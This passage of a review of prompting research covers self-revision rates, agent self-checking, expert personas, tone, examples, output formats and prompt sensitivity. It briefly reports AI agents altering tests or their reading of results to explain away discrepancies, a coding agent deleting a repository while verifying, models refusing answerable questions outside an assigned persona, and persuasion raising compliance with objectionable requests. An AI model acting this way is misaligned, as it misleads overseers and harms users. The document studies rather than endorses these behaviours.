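If a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers (*f*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*b*), the effect of revision depends on its starting accuracy (*a*). At 50% accuracy, it gains 10 percentage points and loses 2.5, a net gain of 7.5, but at 90% it gains 2 and loses 4.5, a net loss of 2.5. Gains and losses are equal when *a* = *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 80% in this example.

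A revision prompt that helped an older model can therefore hurt a newer one that is equally good at checking, because the newer model has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to lose. But a better model may also be better at checking. If the model in the example started at 90% accuracy and changed only 2.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, revision would leave its accuracy unchanged.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published an equivalent formula and measured both rates. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision without outside feedback on newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, and more recent figures can be calculated from their results. The first two rows below come from Yang and colleagues and the rest from Stav and colleagues. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems. In SAT, the model must find true-or-false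 values that satisfy a logical formula.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 45% | 8% | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 24% | 3% | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |

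GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy mainly because it started so high. If it had started at Llama's 71% and had corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at the same rates, it would have gained nearly 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 81% and still gained, because it changed almost none of its right answers to wrong ones. The SAT result supports Kamoi and colleagues' point about easy checks, since values that satisfy a formula are hard to find but easy to verify.

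A rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model detected its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 13.5% to 20.0%. The model fixed 17% of its wrong answers but changed 63% of its right ones, which looks more like guessing again than checking. With so few answers right at the start, almost any change of answer is likely to help. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over fresh attempts, which would have shown whether the review itself helped.

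Rewording the review prompt tends to raise or lower both the share of wrong answers a model fixes and the share of right answers it spoils. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to be more critical, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29% to 49%, averaged over three tests, but the share of right answers it spoiled rose from 9% to 32%. When they prompted it to be more confident, those shares fell to 15% and 4%. They did improve both rates by fine-tuning models on examples that started with either a right or a wrong answer and ended with the right one.

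### Revising for style and completeness

Many of the large gains in *Self-Refine* came from tasks where the fault is visible in the text, such as a badly named variable or a missing word. Revision can help in these cases, but a better first prompt may help more. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original prompt for the concepts task didn't clearly tell the model to use every concept. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after revision. With a prompt that asked for all the concepts, it covered 81.8% at first, but only 75.1% after revision.

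Newer models also improve little when they revise their own answers without guidance. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law exams, essay questions and mathematics. Another model marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. When the models revised their answers for up to five turns without guidance, their scores changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points. GPT-5's score rose from 27.5% to 29.1%.

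Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% in this test, but it reached 75.8% when Lee and colleagues showed the model the checklist after the first draft, and 94.7% when they told it which items it had missed. The models could evidently make many of the improvements but could not identify which ones the checklist required. When they received feedback on only half the items, they addressed those but struggled with the rest.

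The models wrote their first drafts without the checklist, so these gains do not show that revising is better than including the checklist in the original prompt. If the shoe shop wants every refusal to mention the delivery date and offer a discount, it should put both requirements in the first prompt. A second round is more useful for fixing faults that the prompt writer notices only after seeing the draft.

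### Agents that test their own work

A coding agent can run its program and see what happens, so much of its checking brings in new information. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, then replayed the run to that point and graded the solution with the official tests.

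The agents then checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. When an agent's checks indicated an error, the error was real 93% of the time, but when they indicated none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. This figure may overstate the value of checking, because an agent that can test its work later has less reason to get the first version right. The gain is still far larger than those from unguided revision in *RefineBench*.

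The agents' main weaknesses were finding errors and fixing them. Telling them to check their work would not address either, since they already checked almost everything. Luo and colleagues therefore had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger one take over to test and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the successful takeovers. This raised the scores of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, perhaps because the smaller models then learned from repairs of the stronger model's mistakes instead of their own.

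Passing a test also proves little if the test is wrong. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by agents writing engineering simulations. In 28.5% of them, the agent's program and the calculation it used as a check shared an error or untested assumption. In 12%, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to explain away a discrepancy. Even tests written by other people may miss something, because they only approximate what the user wants (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026).

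### How much checking to ask for

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a "check your work" instruction. They compared 17 ways of getting seven recent coding models to verify their work on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs). The simplest method was a prompt telling the agent to run what it had made, inspect the output and fix any faults.

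| Method | Terminal-Bench, average change | SWE-bench Verified, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 points | +3.9 points |
| Same instruction in the user's message | +1.2 points | −1.1 points |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 points | +4.1 to +6.2 points |
| Review by a separate critic (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

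The averages conceal large differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the system prompt instruction raised MiniMax-M2.5's score by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3. The instruction could also cause new mistakes. In one task that Qwen3.7-Max had passed without the instruction, the model deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, lost a file that the task required, and failed.

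Rejecting the agent's work and making it continue raised costs by about half to three-quarters. Using a separate critic raised them by no more than 25%. The critic started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and sent its findings back to the agent. It was always Qwen3.7-Plus, so its advantage may have come from being a different model as well as from the fresh context.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping verification instructions short and putting them in the system prompt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) gives another reason not to demand constant checking. In a preliminary test, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 76.0% of tasks with every step verified, at 2.32 times the normal cost. With only the final steps verified, about 4% of the total, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost.

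## Experiments on roles, tone, examples and output format

Much prompting advice suggests adding something to a request, such as an expert role, an urgent tone, a few solved examples or a required layout for the answer. Roles and tone affect how a model writes far more reliably than how accurate it is. Examples and output formats can help get answers into a usable form, but either can also lower accuracy.

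### Expert roles and factual accuracy

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from the academic benchmark MMLU. The roles ranged from occupations such as software engineer to relationships such as mother and friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The baseline prompt contained only the question. The current version of the study covers nine open-weight models, the newest from 2024.

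No role did significantly better than the baseline. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

Accuracy rose a great deal when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the results. This is unsurprising, since 162 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include the right answer. When they trained programs to choose the role in advance, the programs often did no better than random choice.

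A role does have some effect, however. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so the personas had an effect beyond that of rewording a prompt.

The most favourable evidence for expert roles comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt named an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. But when the prompt named an expert in a very narrow field, such as Minoan civilisation, Gemma 2 27B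 got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on only 11%.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models names and favourite colours, which should not affect their answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Their measure takes the lowest score from a group of irrelevant personas, so chance would produce some drop even if the personas had no effect, but it is unlikely to explain one that large. Adding an irrelevant detail to a role can evidently be riskier than using no role.

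Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, expert personas brought no consistent gain, and matching the expert's field to the question made little difference. Telling the model to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Some models given a persona from the wrong field declined to answer because the question was outside their expertise, in some cases on more than 10 of 25 attempts.

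*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the larger loss with the longer persona.

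They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Almost any persona raised these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, and an expert persona matched to the question did no better than a random one. The gain apparently came from the extra text in the prompt, not from the expertise it described.

### What a role changes

Defenders of role prompts can argue that these are the wrong tests. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether an answer suits its reader, and people often assign a role to set a reply's style or scope. Lennart Meincke, a researcher on the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas are "still immensely useful" for this purpose.

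Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured some of these other effects. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them. Three of the four conditions were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
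|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Specific role, chosen by a second model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the gain in depth offsets the loss of clarity. Roles did best on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs. For explanations, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation, the plain prompt scored 4.44 and the specific role 4.32. The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, so the result partly reflects the model following them. A language model may also rate long, technical answers as more expert, and the answers with specific roles were substantially longer.

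Hu and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. Expert personas raised scores for writing and extracting information, but lowered them for coding. In one example, the prompt asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. With a writing persona, the model added a subject line and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to consider, and its score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. Asking for a subject line and a list directly would be more predictable than relying on a persona. A role is most useful when the prompt writer would recognise the right style but can't describe it.

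### A role that carries responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that roles that give a model a duty and the power to carry it out can make a large difference in teams of agents. An example is "you are responsible for the safety of the whole system and may change any file", as opposed to "You are a safety expert", which describes the model.

In the main experiment, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. No program could meet both goals, so the models had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost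 an average of $1,445 per patient.

Programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 35 or 36 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two less capable models. Transcripts showed that teams did worse because agents kept to their own parts of the program, which made them less likely to test the whole program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one.

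Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to edit anyone's work. They estimate that this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team across the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. The lead alone worked unevenly on two models, and the combination was the most reliable setup they tried.

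Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the prompt told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. The separate critics in Zhang and colleagues' coding experiments may have helped more because they checked completed work, whereas these reviewers approved one part at a time.

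The safety lead's success is not evidence for expert personas, because the role came with a specific job and new permissions, and the study did not test whether the title added anything to them. The team also spent more on treatment as it caught more cases, so the lead changed the team's priorities but did not necessarily make it better at diagnosis. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, a lead without the written specification helped less consistently. All the agents were Claude models.

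### Emotional appeals, threats and tips

Another popular idea is that a model will do better if the prompt says the task is important. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the ends of prompts. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tried 11 such sentences on six models, all now out of date. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of simple language tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark.

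Their average scores over the six models are much less dramatic:

| Test | Plain prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, zero-shot | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, few-shot | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, zero-shot | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

In the first row, adding an emotional sentence raises the score by a third of a point on average, but it lowered GPT-4's average score from 80.75 to 78.96. The headline percentages match the last column, for which Li and colleagues picked the best results after seeing the scores. Even if 11 sentences differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 1.6 standard deviations above their average.

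A low baseline also inflates the 115% figure, which equals the average of a 17% gain over the plain prompts and a 213% gain over prompts from a prompt optimiser, a program that generates and scores candidate prompts. The optimiser's prompts scored only 2.39 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert, so the 213% gain was a rise of about five points.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average. As with roles, higher ratings don't necessarily mean more accurate answers.

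The more recent *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested putting a sentence expressing the user's happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and stronger wording ("I am extremely afraid") made little further difference. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without the emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion was consistently best.

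Zhao and colleagues also trained a program to choose an emotion for each question. It produced more consistent gains than a fixed emotion, but training it required running every training question with all six emotions. The gains were small in most of their tests, so the extra work would be hard to justify.

Bsharat and colleagues' 26 principles included offering the model a tip and warning it of a penalty. When Wharton researchers tested threats and tips in 2025, neither significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. Scores on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. This helps explain why people believe in such tricks. Someone who adds a threat after a wrong answer and then gets a right one has seen a real change, but has no reason to expect the threat to work on the next question.

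Persuasion techniques can make a model more likely to comply with a request, even if they don't make its answers more accurate. In another Wharton study, techniques such as appeals to authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

### Two questions out of fifty

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a small study from Pennsylvania State University, produced evidence that rudeness makes ChatGPT more accurate. Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions and supply the answers. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out", and ran the whole set ten times. Average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for the politest prompts to 84.8% for the rudest.

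On a 50-question test, 80.8% is 40.4 right answers and 84.8% is 42.4, so the gap is two questions. Whether it would appear on other questions depends on how much scores vary from one set of 50 to another. At an accuracy of about 83%, the standard error is:

√(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 50) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points

If the polite and rude prompts had been tested on separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 7.5 points, so a four-point gap could easily arise by chance.

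Dobariya and Kumar used the same questions for every tone, which is a better design because no tone can score higher just by getting easier questions. Only answers that change with the tone affect the gap between scores. But if two wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, the evidence would still be weak, because two answers that change purely by chance change in the same direction half the time.

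Averaging over ten runs reduces a different source of error, the variation in GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt. Dobariya and Kumar's significance tests compared scores across runs, and the difference between very polite and very rude prompts was clearly significant. This is good evidence that the version of GPT-4o tested did better on these 50 questions with these rude phrases, but not that the same would hold for other questions, because every run used the same 50. Repeated runs also can't correct any mistakes in the AI-written answer key.

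Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the experiment in February 2026. GPT-4o's average scores were quite different:

| Tone | 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model, or the settings may have differed. Either way, a small p-value across ten runs did not show that the effect would last.

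The second paper also used 570 MMLU questions and seven tones, adding flattery and threats. The best tone differed from model to model. Neutral prompts did best on GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, polite ones on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and threats on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that tone may affect which internal route a prompt takes, such as a fast or thinking mode, but they could not observe this.

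Other research doesn't show that rude prompts work better in general either. Dobariya and Kumar describe *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very friendly prompts generally scored higher than very rude ones, but the difference was significant only in some humanities subjects.

### Tone and computing cost

The same researchers then looked at how much text the models wrote. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used the 570 questions and four models again, this time asking for step-by-step reasoning. They also reworded the tones and added a neutral instruction where the earlier experiment had used no prefix. A comparison of the two papers shows how little of the effect of threats survived these changes:

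| Model | Threatening minus neutral, first experiment | Threatening minus neutral, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 points | +0.9 points |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 points | −1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 points | −1.2 points |

The effect changed sign between the first and second experiments for three of the four models. For example, threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to improve its output in the first experiment but worsen it in the second.

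The main finding was that the number of output tokens varied by up to 44.3% with tone, much more than accuracy did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens per answer to polite prompts and 1,222 to neutral ones. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 223 tokens for rude prompts to 291 for flattering ones. A difference this large could matter to a company answering millions of questions.

Tone may not be the cause, however, because Kumar and Dobariya kept the prefixes similar in length but made different requests in them. In the rude prefix, they told the model to answer immediately and not to "give any extra text", and in the very rude one they demanded an answer "without any useless commentary". In the neutral prefix they asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", and in the polite one they asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. A fairer test would put "give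 no extra text" in both a rude and a polite prompt. A polite request for a short answer might shorten the output just as much.

In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2026), Kumar says that responses get shorter with rude and threatening language and longer with polite and flattering language. That broadly holds for the two OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more for rude prompts than for neutral ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that most users can no longer use GPT-4o. The case for being rude to a current model is therefore very weak.

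### When examples help

Adding examples to a prompt has worked much better than adding insults, especially with older models. GPT-3 scored far higher on LAMBADA when several examples showed that the answer had to be one word. As the model grew, its scores also rose faster with examples than with instructions alone. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still cites this finding, along with the standard advice to add examples when a plain request fails. The trend gave reason to expect that today's much larger models would benefit from examples even more.

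On reasoning problems, however, examples no longer seem to help strong models much. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, with prompts containing eight worked solutions chosen by several methods. Strong models usually did no better with the examples than without them, and sometimes did worse. Changing the number of examples rarely helped. The paper concludes that the examples now mainly show the model how to lay out its answer.

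Examples can do more harm to reasoning models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked solutions taken from a benchmark significantly lowered these models' performance. The most advanced reasoning model tested did better with no examples than with either these solutions or ones written by a model. A plain instruction to reason step by step brought only marginal gains.

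The paper's explanation is that examples both guide and distract the model. A model that has seen eight short solutions may try to match their style and layout while solving the new problem. This might be worthwhile for a model that would otherwise skip the intermediate steps, but a reasoning model already has a method, often a better one than the examples show. This explanation is plausible, but there may be other causes. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios that break the rules of the real world, also found that examples consistently lowered scores, but states that the reason is unclear.

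These results also affect how researchers should judge new techniques, because many papers use few-shot chain-of-thought prompting as the baseline. If that baseline now does worse than just asking the question, a new method can beat it without improving on what an ordinary user would get. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* therefore recommends zero-shot prompts for measuring reasoning.

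The tests used problems such as mathematics, which have a public standard of correctness that a strong model has already learned. Examples can still help current models by conveying a rule that the prompt doesn't state, as past decisions could for the shoe shop's 30-day limit. A written rule might work as well, so a fair test would compare the examples with the best description of what they show.

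Examples are probably most useful for conventions that are easier to show than to describe, such as how a brand writes its product names. But the model may also copy features the writer didn't mean to specify. If all the shop's examples concern boots and end in REFUSE, the model could treat either feature as part of the pattern. Varied examples reduce this risk.

### Forcing the output into a format

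Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in a fixed format. The most common is JSON, which stores information in labelled fields, for example {"decision": "REFUSE"}. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, but the model may not produce it. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero at each step, so the system picks only from the remaining tokens.

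This can interfere with reasoning. Suppose a model without built-in reasoning is about to answer the question about the boots. It gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", which would start a sentence counting the days, 0.06 to ACCEPT and 0.04 to REFUSE. If the format allows only ACCEPT or REFUSE, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the model will probably accept a late return. Without the constraint, it would probably have counted 32 days and refused.

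*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) compared constrained JSON, instructions to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. Strict formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks, while the two-step method did almost as well as free text. On classification tasks, a strict format could help. It greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on a medical diagnosis test, probably because it limited the model to valid choices.

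The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, objected in a rebuttal that the prompts for structured and free-form answers differed in more than format. It reported that structured answers did better once the prompts matched. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but a fair test of formats does need prompts that otherwise match.

More recent experiments support parts of both positions. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output lowered accuracy for most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, whether or not the system enforced the format. Some of the loss therefore comes from the request itself, since the model has to solve the problem and manage the layout in the same output. Recent closed models, whose weights are not public, showed almost no loss. Open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned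 first, either through extended thinking or by answering freely and then reformatting the answer.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to strict formats. With matched prompts and output formats, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding, although reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning in free text. The paper also argues that when the prompt asks for the format the system enforces, constrained decoding removes only invalid answers and so should do no harm. This argument is convincing if an answer in the wrong format is worthless, but less so if a person or a second program could have read the free-text answer, as in the two-step method.

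The disagreement is therefore partly about what to compare. If the output must be JSON, enforcing the format seems better than relying on the model to follow it unaided. But letting the model reason freely before producing JSON is usually safer than making it reason in JSON.

The switch from free reasoning to a strict format has to come at the right time. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) tested small models that reasoned freely until a particular token triggered the strict format. In one version, the trigger could appear too early and cut the reasoning short, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 30%. Waiting until the model had finished its answer fixed this, produced valid output every time, and added only 5 to 20 tokens.

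Small models can also produce a valid format without understanding the task. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored format and content separately. Constrained decoding ended the format errors, but the content could still be wrong, and the extent depended on the model's size. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that a strict format takes up more of a small model's limited capacity. It calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema", where the schema defines the required fields. If the shop's software receives {"decision": "ACCEPT"} for boots delivered 32 days ago, it will accept the return because the format is valid. Adding fields for the two dates would let the software count the days itself.

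## Experiments that reword a prompt and keep its meaning

A gain from a prompting technique means little if a synonym or a line break can change the score just as much. Researchers measure this prompt sensitivity by rewording the prompt while keeping the task the same. They found some very large differences in models from before 2025. Researchers later traced many of these to the scoring method, but rewording still affects newer models on some tasks.

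### Measuring the spread

In a typical experiment, a researcher writes several prompts that ask for the same thing but differ in wording, punctuation, layout or the order of their examples. A model answers the same questions with each prompt at the same settings. The simplest measure of sensitivity is the spread, which is the best score minus the worst. If the model sorts 79, 80, 82, 84 and 85 of 100 requests correctly with five versions of the shoe shop's prompt, the spread is six points.

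The spread between the best and worst scores never shrinks as a researcher adds prompts, and some of it is due to chance. Suppose ten prompts would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 200 questions. The expected spread is still about 10 percentage points. Testing every prompt on the same questions removes much of this error.

Outputs vary between runs of the same prompt, and keeping the meaning constant across rewordings does not remove this variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that it accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs. A researcher who runs each prompt once can easily mistake it for an effect of wording, so a careful experiment also repeats each prompt unchanged.

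### The order and layout of examples

Some of the largest early effects came from reordering examples. In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled examples. Changing only the order of those examples moved the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near the prompt's end, and words common in its training text. When three positive reviews came before a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

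They measured the bias by replacing the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received with "N/A". If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer becomes "Negative". This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made results more stable across prompts. The model could evidently distinguish positive from negative reviews better than its uncorrected answers showed.

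Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Accuracy on film reviews ranged from about 50% to over 85%, and a good order for one model could be bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over different sets and orders of examples, compared with 10.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But its standard deviation was still 7.3 points on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025) also found that order had a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

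In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of the prompts and kept the examples and their order fixed. One format might use "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE:", or one might label the options with letters and another with Roman numerals. They compared ten equivalent formats for each of 53 tasks.

The spread between formats reached an often-quoted 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median spread was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the maximum was 56 and the median 6.4. Larger models, more examples and training on instructions did not eliminate the spread. Formats also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, changing the format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time.

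*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. Tokenisation gives some reason to expect layout to matter, but little reason to expect effects this large.

### Instructions that change the ranking

Most benchmarks give every model the same instruction. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is a fair way to compare models, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and people removed the bad ones. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

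For 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two instructions that reversed the order of most pairs of models. These are extreme cases from a large set, since a task with 175 paraphrases has 15,225 pairs of instructions, and each instruction was tested on only 100 questions. Kendall's W measures agreement across all the instructions at once. It is 1 when every instruction produces the same ranking of the models and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 for ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and between 0.63 and 0.87 for 15 harder reasoning tasks, so rankings on the harder tasks were fairly stable, though far from fixed.

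Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that the right summary depends on who will use it. A company that plans to search for a good instruction should compare models by their scores on their best instructions, while the average better reflects how a model will handle whatever its users type. On the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on average because they failed on many paraphrases.

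### One hundred answers to every question

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of wording from variation between runs by asking each question 100 times with each prompt. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now superseded, at temperature 0. The 198 multiple-choice questions came from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%.

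The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer in a set sentence ("The correct answer is..."). A second prompt left out that sentence. A third began with "Please answer the following question", and a fourth began with "I order you to answer the following question".

Meincke and colleagues also set three standards for passing a question. A model had to be right in all 100 runs, which would suit work where no error is acceptable, in at least 90, or in at least 51, which would suit a system that takes a majority vote. These are GPT-4o's approximate pass rates, calculated from its reported margins over guessing:

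| Prompt | Right 100 times | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with answer sentence | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| No answer sentence | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| "Please" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |

The choice of standard affected the results more than the choice of prompt. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o was usually right on nearly half the questions but always right on fewer than a third. The report compares these rates with the 25% expected from guessing and finds no significant advantage at the strictest standard. But 25% is a high baseline for that standard, because a guesser would reach it only by repeating the same guess every time a question was asked, and would pass almost no questions by guessing afresh.

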